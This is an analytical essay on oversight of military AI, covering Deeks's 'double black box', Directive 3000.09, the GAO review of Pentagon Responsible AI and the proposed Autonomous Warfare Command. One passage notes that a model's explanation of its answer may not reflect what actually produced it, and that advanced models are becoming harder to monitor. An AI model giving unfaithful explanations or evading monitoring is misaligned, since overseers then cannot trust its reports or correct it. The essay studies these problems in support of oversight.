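Some of the people subject to oversight have come to value it. Robert Gates, who had run the CIA, said in 1993 that professionals there saw congressional oversight as "a protection against the misuse of the Agency by executive authority" (quoted by CNAS, a Washington think tank, in 2019). Pike's findings support his claim, since officers who had advised against an operation had nobody outside the White House to tell. Officers with doubts about how a commander uses AI might one day value a committee that asks about their concerns.

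### The case for secrecy

Intelligence agencies have real secrets to protect. A source whose name gets out may die, and an enemy who learns that somebody is reading his messages will change his codes. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden could not have succeeded if it had been publicly debated beforehand. William Colby, who ran the CIA during the Church and Pike inquiries, argued that even its total budget should stay secret, because foreign services could use it to estimate American capabilities.

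Oversight also has drawbacks. Zegart reports that in 2009 the Department of Homeland Security spent the equivalent of 66 years of one person's work answering questions from Congress. Legislators, or at least their committees, also sometimes leak. The Pike report, for example, reached a newspaper after the House had voted to withhold it.

These arguments are much stronger for keeping secrets from an enemy than from Congress. The North Vietnamese knew they were being bombed in Cambodia. General Bruce Palmer, who had commanded troops in Vietnam, wrote that the false reports had nothing to do with hiding the raids from the enemy or protecting the crews. Kissinger defended the secrecy on diplomatic grounds, saying that Cambodia's ruler and North Vietnam had both chosen not to protest and that an announcement might have forced them to. That is a reason not to announce the raids publicly, but it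 does not explain why the Pentagon gave a Senate committee a false account in 1973.

Officials have also overstated the damage that disclosure would do. Ford stopped giving documents to Pike's committee in September 1975 after it released four words from a CIA summary, "and greater communications security". The White House said these words revealed that the United States was listening to Egyptian military communications. Haines notes that Kissinger had already given the same information to two journalists writing a book about him. Colby's warning about the budget also appears overstated, since the government has published the total every year since 2007 without obvious harm.

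The Church Committee found a workable compromise by holding most of its hearings in private, examining a few cases on television, and publishing its conclusions. Oversight of military AI could be divided in a similar way. If an enemy learned that a targeting program never flags ambulances, he could move his rockets in them, so a committee should hear about that rule in private. He would gain very little from knowing how many of the program's recommendations officers rejected last year, or how many were wrong, so those figures could be made public.

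## Is AI harder to oversee than earlier secret programs?

The Pentagon can tell a committee in private how a targeting program treats ambulances only if somebody there knows. In most earlier scandals, somebody knew the facts. Major Knight knew where the bombs had really fallen in Cambodia, and the officials behind the Iran-Contra network knew what they were hiding from Congress. With AI, even the people who know about a secret system may not understand how it works. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination of secrecy and opacity a "double black box" and argues in her 2025 book of that name that it will weaken almost every existing check on the executive.

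### What each box hides

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. Deeks describes two, one inside the other. The outer box is government secrecy, which keeps out the public and most legislators and judges. The inner box is the AI itself, because its users, and often its programmers, can't tell why it recommended one thing over another. So even a senator with full clearance might not be able to learn why a program ranked one house above its neighbor.

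Deeks, writing in Just Security, is concerned with whether a government acts lawfully and effectively, answers for its mistakes, and gives reasons for its decisions.

Few secret operations ever reach a court, so much of the responsibility for keeping them legal falls to the agencies' own lawyers. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, explains why AI makes this job harder. Lawyers will struggle to determine what data an algorithm was trained on and whether the government collected any of it without a required warrant. Some laws also assume that a person will make a particular judgment, so it is unclear whether software may make it instead. And because engineers decide which outcomes the software should favor, they gain power over operations and lawyers lose it.

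Secrecy also makes policy worse, because fewer people can spot a bad idea. Deeks's example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the Johnson administration told Congress that two American destroyers had been attacked, though the attack had not happened. She thinks Congress would probably not have given Johnson such broad authority to fight in Vietnam if more officials and legislators had known the truth. AI further reduces the number of people who can spot a bad idea, since only some of those with access can judge whether the software is any good.

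Deeks warns of "double unaccountability" for mistakes. When a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the CIA or the military carried it out. If the strike used AI, even people who know who carried it out may not be able to tell whether the operator, the engineers or the company was at fault. Volvo has dealt with this problem for its self-driving cars by accepting responsibility for accidents in advance, but few others have done the same. Officials could already decline to explain a decision because it was secret, and with AI they may also be unable to explain it.

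Some AI systems are easier to understand than others. If a program flags every truck within 500 meters of a launch site, anyone can follow its reasoning. It is harder to explain the output of systems that learn their own patterns from examples, as large AI models do. People's reasoning can also be hard to know, and an analyst may justify a choice with a reason he thought of afterward. But investigators can question him under oath, compare his account with his colleagues' and punish him for lying.

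Secrecy alone kept most of Congress from knowing about the bombing of Cambodia and the CIA's prisons. Opaque software therefore matters most for the few overseers who have access to secret programs.

### Trade secrets

Companies add a barrier unrelated to national security. A supplier may refuse to show its training data to a committee aide with a clearance because it treats the data as a trade secret. Pentagon officials can be refused for the same reason. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book for Lawfare by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, repeats Deeks's warning that companies might withhold data or algorithms from the government, or misrepresent how well their systems work. The public has even less access, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors.

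Earlier secret programs also used companies, such as the phone companies that helped the NSA with its wiretaps. But the NSA had built its own list of phone numbers and could correct it once the judges objected. When an agency buys a model, the people who best understand it work for the company that sold it.

This barrier is easier to remove than the other two because a customer as large as the Pentagon can refuse to buy a system unless the contract gives it and its auditors access. Congress could also require disclosure. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

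### Speed, expertise and constant change

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants to use AI to cut the time it takes to write orders in a conflict from several weeks to an hour, according to a transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). Much of that time is probably wasted on paperwork, but some of it gives lawyers and worried officers a chance to object.

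Cyber operations leave even less time. In a March lecture, Deeks accepted that the United States will need tools that answer an attack faster than people can, but she feared that two countries' tools could clash and escalate into a full conflict "almost accidentally" (Handrinos 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*). Two programs could start a conflict in minutes, while American law gives a president 48 hours to report to Congress after sending forces into hostilities.

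Speed is less of an obstacle to review after the fact, and Congress never approved individual strikes in advance. But the number of strikes to review grows. At the Iran war's pace of about 340 targets a day, an auditor who spent half an hour on each would need 170 hours to review one day's strikes.

Even overseers who have enough time may not understand AI well enough to oversee it. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed many officials who readily admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Deeks also quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who observed that senior officials make decisions about technologies "that did not exist at the time of their education". Even the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing the military's use of AI is short of specialists. It had filled three of its 10 positions by February 2026,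 according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Nuclear weapons and spy satellites were also technically difficult, but Congress found people who could explain them. An expert on a particular warhead could rely on that knowledge for years because the warhead stayed much the same. But AI systems keep changing after approval. If a company updates its model every month, a yearly review examines one version in twelve. A fault present in only one version has an 11 in 12 chance of escaping the review. The review will eventually catch a fault that stays, but on average only after about six months of use.

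Longer inquiries fall further behind the programs they examine. The GAO report on responsible AI took about two years. A program updated monthly would have gone through about two dozen versions in that time.

The Pentagon can also replace a model. Michael said in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its work with one company's models to other providers after a dispute with that company. He also said that the leading model changes about every three months. Tests of the old model are of little use for judging its replacement, even if the analyst's interface looks the same.

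An update can change the behavior of every copy of an AI system overnight. Human units also change, and they aren't recertified each time someone leaves. But soldiers come and go a few at a time, and their colleagues notice if a newcomer is reckless.

### Deeks's remedies

Most of Deeks's proposals copy procedures that the government already uses for other secrets, because she thinks politicians agree more easily on procedures than on substance. She wants Congress to pass a framework law, modeled on the covert action rules, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security. Congress would also require regular reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations, and ban AI from nuclear command and control. She also wants a joint committee on AI whose permanent staff would build expertise.

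Deeks would have executive branch lawyers get involved while engineers are still choosing the data. Several agencies would review high-risk tools together, as they did for targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden, and an independent board of experts with access to secrets would add another check. Deeks also counts on unusual overseers, such as foreign allies and technology companies, who see part of what the government does and have something it needs. She is skeptical of treaties because countries would find it hard to enforce limits on one another's secret software.

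Patel thinks reports to Congress would be an improvement but sees a problem with modeling them on covert action and war powers rules, which assume distinct events, such as a decision to arm a rebel group. An AI system that supports a headquarters may run day and night, so Congress would have to define which of its many outputs must be reported. Even a rule that covered every new system would miss new uses of old ones. Patel also asks whether legislators and their staffs could evaluate the information they received.

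Patel doubts even more that technology companies will restrain the agencies. The companies have pressed for more AI in national security and warned against regulation, so they have little reason to slow down a customer. She also points out that the agencies' chief AI officers have to both promote AI and oversee its use. Separating the two jobs might help, though it could also leave the overseers with little influence.

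Patel's most practical suggestion is to publish more. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to keep yearly inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and she would have them publish unclassified summaries. Congress has already required the executive to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. Even with parts blacked out, the public has learned from them how some programs work and whether agencies followed the rules.

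Deeks's remedies mainly reduce government secrecy (the outer box) by letting more people learn what the government is doing, but they do much less to make the AI itself understandable (the inner box). The presidential signature is still useful because it makes a particular civilian responsible for a system even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

### Reports that AI writes and secrets that AI manages

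AI is also changing the documents that overseers rely on. At the June event, Michael described loading the papers for a yearly report to Congress into an AI tool and having it write the draft. He said this took five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) links his remark to one made in April by Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Glassman recalled telling a short-staffed team to try the Pentagon's AI tool on a required report. About a week later, the team called the result its best in five years. Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot check that opinion.

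The Pentagon has good reason to want help writing its reports to Congress. It owed about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Writing them would take about 140 people a full year at 200 hours per report, but only four people at five hours per report. Faster writing might get Congress its reports on time and free staff for more useful work.

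But some of those 200 hours are probably valuable to Congress. An official who has to write an account of a program calls the people who run it, notices that two figures disagree and finds out why. A model that drafts from a stack of papers can repeat their errors and omissions, and it may add its own. When the interviewer asked about false statements by AI, Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and compared the tools to a web browser. He said that 1.5 million people use the tools and that 50,000 people, about one for every thirty users, had taken an hour of training. If busy congressional aides then ask another model to summarize the report, the Pentagon could inform Congress about a program without anyone on either side thinking hard about it.

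The second change concerns what overseers and the public may read. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to manage classification. The trial is due to start within six months. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that if the trial succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. These decisions first make a piece of information secret, and until now specially designated officials have made them.

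The classification system that automation would replace works badly. The Air Force has described outdated guides, many errors and frequent overclassification, and the department has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling and that the great majority of information isn't especially sensitive. A faster system could therefore make a lot of material public. Wallin also warned that it could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases.

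Accountability depends heavily on what the system learns to treat as secret. If its makers train it on past decisions, it may reproduce the habit of classifying too much. It could also help decide who may read the records of other AI systems, which would make AI part of both of Deeks's black boxes, government secrecy and the opacity of AI itself. An overseer can ask a designated official why a document is secret, and someone should still have to answer that question once the software is in use. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use.

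### The case that AI is easier to audit

There is a strong argument that, contrary to Deeks, AI is easier to oversee than human organizations. Major Knight burned his records, but software can log every input and recommendation, which version produced each recommendation, and when an officer clicked "approve".

Rerunning a program with one input changed is most useful on a large scale. Suppose testers suspect that a program is too quick to mark white pickup trucks as military vehicles. They can run it on 10,000 pictures, rerun it with only the color of the trucks changed, and count how often its answer changes. A human unit could not take such a test, because the soldiers would remember the first run. Testers can also run the same pictures through every update, which solves much of the problem of unreviewed versions. The defense policy act for 2026 already requires a standard way of assessing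 the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

Overseers can use AI too. The Senate's report on the CIA's prisons drew on six million pages. At two minutes a page, reading them all carefully once would take one person 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of work. A model could do a first search in days and pick out the pages that contradict one another. It could do the same with targeting logs, which are more orderly than old cables and e-mails.

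Overseers can measure how often a system is wrong without seeing inside it. If 3 percent of a program's recommendations are mistaken, a random sample of 1,000 would turn up about 30 errors and estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point, whether the program had made 13,000 recommendations or 13 million. Three people spending half an hour on each recommendation could check the sample in about a month. Deeks's inner box is therefore a much smaller obstacle to judging whether a system works than to explaining why it picked a particular house.

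*Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a post on the personal blog Higher Education Whisperer written after a talk by Deeks in Australia, objects that engineers can open the inner box too, by building AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. Engineers can build such systems, but a model's plausible explanation may not describe what produced its answer, so testers would have to check it as they would check a person's. Better technology may not make supervision easier either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

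### Who holds the logs?

All these advantages depend on somebody keeping the data and the old versions of the software. A useful log also includes what the officer saw and did. Rogelberg notes that the Pentagon has never passed a financial audit, so its AI records may be incomplete.

Even a complete log can't show what was actually at the target of a strike. After the Kabul strike, security camera footage and people who knew Zemari Ahmadi revealed the truth about his car. To calculate an error rate, auditors need someone to investigate a sample of strikes on the ground or with independent evidence. Otherwise, they can measure only how often officers agreed with the software.

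If a command holds the only copy of the log, it can delete or change entries that embarrass it. A supplier might do the same to protect its product's reputation, and the office that runs the program might do so to protect its budget. The safest arrangement would send a copy of each entry, as soon as the software creates it, to someone outside all three, such as an inspector general. Engineers can also link the entries mathematically, so that changing one later would be detectable. Neither measure would stop an officer from entering a false location in the first place, as in the Cambodia reports. A single store of every targeting decision would also be valuable to foreign spies, so the military could reasonably insist on strict protection.

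Access is a separate problem from custody. Michael explained that the Pentagon's secret work runs on specialized clouds cut off from other systems, so overseers need the department's cooperation even to see it. Relations were already poor in September 2026, when *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing* (Mascaro and Finley, 2026) reported that both Democrats and Republicans were accusing a Defense Department leader of being opaque about the military's priorities.

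That month, three senior Democratic senators asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate reported AI failures. In one case, the military reportedly called off an operation after a special operations command distributed intelligence containing false information, possibly invented by AI (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). With a log, investigators could check whether a model had written the false passage and who had passed it on, instead of having to rely on what people remembered.

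The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense policy act would set up a program to report, track and analyze AI incidents. Meanwhile, some legislators were still trying to find out what records exist. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that in late October, the senior minority members of two House committees requested a private briefing on the government's rules for keeping AI-related documents and on its contracts with suppliers. They had to ask because minority members generally can't issue subpoenas by themselves.

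## What checks on military AI operate inside the Pentagon now?

Congress gets most of its information about military AI from the Pentagon's own records and reviews, so its oversight depends heavily on how well the department checks its own systems. The most formal check is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Looser guidelines cover the hundreds of other AI systems the department uses. Some offices that apply these rules are short of staff, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considers slow approvals themselves a danger.

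### Three signatures, twice

The Department of Defense's current policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires two rounds of approval for a weapon such as a drone that can search an area for tanks and attack them without asking anyone. Before formal development can begin, the project needs approval from the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the military's second most senior officer). Before troops can use the drone, the undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the undersecretary for acquisition. These approvals are in addition to the usual checks that every weapon goes through, as an article in War on the Rocks notes.

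Undersecretaries are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Both undersecretaries and the vice chairman must sign, so either civilian can stop the weapon. This is civilian control in its narrow sense, and it comes early enough to be effective.

Many weapons don't need the senior review, and some AI systems fall outside the directive altogether. The examples in this table illustrate its categories.

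| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | No | Local defense of a crewed vessel |
| Supervised gun on a robot vehicle that fires at attacking drones | No | Defends an uncrewed vehicle against equipment |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt | No | Nonlethal, and aimed only at equipment |
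| Drone that hunts tanks by itself | Yes, twice | Autonomous and lethal |
| The same drone, retrained to hunt trucks in cities | Yes, twice more | Very different targets and surroundings |
| Maven, or an AI agent that attacks computer networks | No | Outside the directive |

Most of the exemptions are for defense against fast attacks, when a crew may have only seconds to respond. The exemption for robot vehicles, added in the 2023 version, is more debatable. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, as long as the robot defends itself against equipment and not people.

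The directive has two safeguards against misuse of the exemptions. The acquisition chief must make sure programs record why they consider a weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption unless the senior officials approve. Under this rule, an American commander using Altius drones, which can carry out a mission unaided, could not drop the step in which an operator approves each attack without the officials' approval. But if a commander did, probably only people inside the command would notice.

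### What a weapon has to prove

Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. The weapon has to finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do. Operators need controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

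The limits on time and area partly answer the question about the tanks that scattered before the drones arrived. If the commander approved an attack within five kilometers over the next half hour, the drones would have to stop at those limits. The directive doesn't set a maximum area or period, and it doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one inside the approved limits.

The design of all these weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of war, and even functions of the same weapon. A commander may meet the standard by deciding where, when and why to release the weapon, and nobody has to steer it or approve each shot. One fixed rule would not work well for both a torpedo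 and a jammer, but flexible wording also makes it hard for an outsider to say that any particular weapon breaks the policy.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this one of the directive's significant loopholes. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The military may not have been developing any weapons that the review covers, or programs may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

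Outsiders know little about what has happened since. After the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been reviewed, were under review or would be reviewed. Three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming." Some secrecy about the weapons is reasonable, since an enemy could use details of their sensors and targets. But publishing the number of reviews, approvals and refusals would reveal much less, and it would show whether the required signatures are a real obstacle or a formality.

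### The rewrite ordered in June

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The defense committees may know more, because the secretary must by law tell them about any change to the directive and explain it within 30 days.

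The memorandum only hints at what the update will contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It doesn't tell the Pentagon whether to keep the standard of appropriate human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. If operators must be able to correct a drone in flight, this could be stricter than the current policy, since nobody can do that after the drone loses its radio link. If correction between flights is enough, the definition requires much less.

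The new memorandum also leaves accountability with commanders and agency heads. Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations observe that this places responsibility in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The chain ends with an elected president, so the arrangement fits the narrow definition of civilian control, but it gives Congress and the public no new way to learn how AI was used. The memorandum also rescinded the October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which were the basis for yearly inventories of high-impact AI. Faiza Patel had wanted agencies to publish summaries of those inventories. The administration gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy with its own reporting requirements.

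Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough to analyze the risks. In a letter that month, he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets, from attacking American troops by mistake. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights.

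A yearly review has advantages, because just over ten years passed between the directive's first two versions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has not had a fixed revision cycle before. It also proposes a much wider scope, in which the Pentagon would treat the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would address the oddity in the table's last row, where a program that influences thousands of strikes does not need a review that a single type of drone must pass twice.

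Extending the current procedure to such software would be difficult, however. Three senior officials can study a new drone before it enters service, but they can't personally review a targeting program every time its supplier updates it. They would need to approve limits on what an update may change and fully review only the larger changes. The directive already similarly requires a new review of a modified weapon only when it differs substantially from the one officials approved.

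### Who tests the weapons?

The officials who sign off on a weapon need evidence from people who aren't trying to sell it to them. Congress created an office of operational testing in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own purchases. Operational tests use ordinary troops in conditions close to combat. The Senate confirms the office's director, who reports to the secretary and sends Congress a yearly assessment of the programs the office oversees.

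Under Directive 3000.09, this office evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous testing, and it sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. It also approves the plans for operational tests, but only for the largest programs and others on its oversight list. The services must still test everything else, but the directive doesn't require this office to approve the plans for those tests.

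A program's cost is a poor guide to how much independent testing it needs. The office's list favors expensive programs, which is unsurprising since Congress set up the office to oversee tanks and aircraft. But small drones are cheap, and their riskiest part may be software that costs almost nothing to copy.

Good testing also takes many trials. If a drone attacks the wrong thing once in every hundred missions, it has a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 trials without an error (0.99³⁰). Testers would need about 300 trials to reduce that chance to 5 percent. They can run some of these trials in simulation, but then they need people who can tell whether the simulation is realistic.

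The office now has far fewer of those people. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work the services already do and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The administration has also proposed cutting the office's budget. A smaller office could still do well if it concentrated on the riskiest systems, but it would have little capacity to add dozens of fast-moving AI programs to its list.

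### GAO's look at ten projects

Most of the Pentagon's AI is not a weapon and never goes through the directive's senior review. The department's main policy for all its AI is called Responsible AI. It began with five ethical principles in February 2020. Under these, people stay responsible for AI, and systems should avoid unintended bias, be open to audit, work reliably for defined purposes and have a way to be switched off. A deputy secretary's memo in May 2021 added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

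The best public evidence on the Pentagon's internal checks on military AI is the report GAO published on October 14, 2026. The Pentagon's AI office, which is in charge of AI policy, had counted 378 uses of AI in the department, but its officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one project. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, lists the ten as the five main services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

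| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Have you identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has your organization begun to set up an oversight body? | 9 yes |
| Has it begun to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |

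The three "don't know" answers are the most worrying. Continuous monitoring lets an operator discover that an update has made a system worse, and it produces the records that investigators need later. GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Their managers may not have decided yet, but monitoring is much easier to build into a system at the start than to add afterward.

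Two practical complaints may matter more than the totals. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the sensitive work is done. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data or algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Directive 3000.09 says the technology and data in autonomous weapons should be transparent to, and auditable by, the relevant personnel. The Air Force's answer suggests that the department sometimes buys products that make this impossible.

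Officials also told GAO that they wanted more help from people who understood the guidelines, but there are few such people. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an ethicist, for the division that runs Responsible AI. Oliverio reported that the division had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was reorganizing. In April 2026, the office's records showed 29 of the 64 tasks from the 2022 plan as unfinished.

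The department also has a council where its parts can work out such problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department had problems during the gap that they thought a meeting could have helped solve. The Air Force, for example, was building its own AI governance system and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council has met since, but it has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

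GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. By October 22 it had done neither, but the report had come out only eight days earlier. The Pentagon has had longer to act on an earlier request, in which GAO asked the AI office for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out this and other earlier recommendations on AI.

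### What ten cases cannot show

GAO cautions that its ten answers don't describe the whole department. Even if it had picked the projects at random, ten would be too few for a precise estimate. Four projects out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent, or 46 to 279 of the 378 reported uses.

The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own projects, which they have reasons to describe favorably. The questions covered policies and plans more than results, and whether a project follows the tenets doesn't determine whether it works well. A project that follows every tenet could still pick the wrong targets. Most of the answers date from before January 2026, when the Pentagon changed what it meant by Responsible AI, although GAO updated its descriptions of the projects until March.

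The staffing numbers and the council's missed meetings don't have these weaknesses, because they are facts about the whole department. They are enough to show that its central oversight of AI was thin in 2025 and early 2026, but not whether this has led to a bad strike.

### A new meaning for "responsible"

The Pentagon's 2022 plan treated Responsible AI as a way to make systems trustworthy, so soldiers would be willing to use them. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. It also made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. That month, the department began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

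The older meaning is about whether a system works, whether people can understand it and whether someone can turn it off. The newer meaning is about whether the company that made the system can restrict what the military does with it. There is a democratic argument for the newer meaning, because voters did not elect the company. But removing usage restrictions from a model does not make it reliable or test whether it is.

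The change could also affect weapons without anyone editing Directive 3000.09. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, which it spells out, and with the 2022 Responsible AI plan, which it only cites. The January strategy requires the AI office to bring the department's existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. If the office rewrites the plan, the standard for weapons may change too.

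Still, the old guidelines were never very strong. Czyz told NPR that they came from a memo, not a department instruction, so projects that departed from them broke no binding rule. The new strategy also didn't cause the council's long gap, which began in late 2024 and ended before the strategy existed.

### The case against delay

Hegseth argues that oversight can do harm too, and that troops suffer for it. At SpaceX in January, he complained of staff and committee work that takes months or years, and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to the country than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as people want.

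Hegseth's best example is drone defense. Cheap attack drones change quickly, and a base that waits a year for approval to buy a new interceptor may face different drones by the time it arrives. In October he ordered the department to speed up this work. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If a weapon that would have saved lives takes six months to approve, reports on the risks of AI won't include the people who died in the meantime.

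This argument is strong against ordinary purchasing, which has many layers of paperwork, but weaker against the senior review in Directive 3000.09. A supervised system that shoots down drones attacking a base doesn't need that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent needs. If the Pentagon's 2019 statement was right, the review had not held up any weapon in its first seven years. It could still have slowed innovation if program managers avoided promising designs because they feared the extra signatures. The department could support that claim by publishing how many weapons have entered the review and how long each one took.

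The wish to avoid delay also can't justify leaving seven of ten Responsible AI positions empty, because reviews go faster when more people can do them. The department itself argued in 2022 that soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust, so good testing would speed up adoption.

### Inspectors general and military lawyers

Inspectors general and lawyers can object to a program after its managers are satisfied with it. An evaluation that the DoD Office of Inspector General began in 2024 found that the AI office was late in producing both an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The delays left others in the department unsure what the AI office was responsible for and caused confusion between it and the department's chief information officer. The evaluation came nearly two years before GAO's report, so some of the problems GAO found are older than the current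 administration.

President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies. A federal judge later found that the dismissals had broken the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In September 2025, Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the department handles complaints to inspectors general and said there would be no more anonymous ones. He argued that frivolous accusations had hurt officers' careers. Unfounded complaints do harm, but an analyst who thinks a commander trusts a faulty targeting program has good reason to hide his name. He might fear poor ratings like those Major Knight received after questioning the false Cambodia reports.

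The directive requires lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department intends to buy or modify, including weapons exempt from the senior review. In February 2025, Hegseth decided to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". Civilian leaders are entitled to choose their advisers, but this decision may make the lawyers who review weapons more reluctant to object. The reviews are not normally public, so outsiders can't tell whether they have become more lenient.

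### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A four-star general or admiral would lead it, and each service would set up its own command to supply it. The new combatant command is meant to put the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters.

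Its leader would answer to the defense secretary and, through the secretary, to the president, as other combatant commanders do. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is responsible for the work. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who had been running the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. West and his deputy report directly to Hegseth.

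The command would also have "service-like authorities", meaning it would help to buy its own weapons and shape the careers of the people who use them. Combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the services have bought. Today the people who carry out strikes and the people who buy the software can blame each other for a mistake. A commander responsible for both would find it harder to shift the blame, but would also have a reason to overlook faults in weapons the command had chosen, which makes independent testing more important.

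Special Operations Command is the closest precedent. Congress gave it similar authorities in the 1980s, and much later strengthened the role of a civilian assistant secretary who supervises how the command organizes, trains and equips its forces. Congress could require a similar civilian supervisor for autonomous warfare.

They may have to act quickly. A new combatant command of this kind needs a law. But if Congress doesn't pass one, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a November 30 memo from West and his deputy that Vincent (2026) reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth could therefore start much of the work with the powers he already has, although Congress would still control the money.

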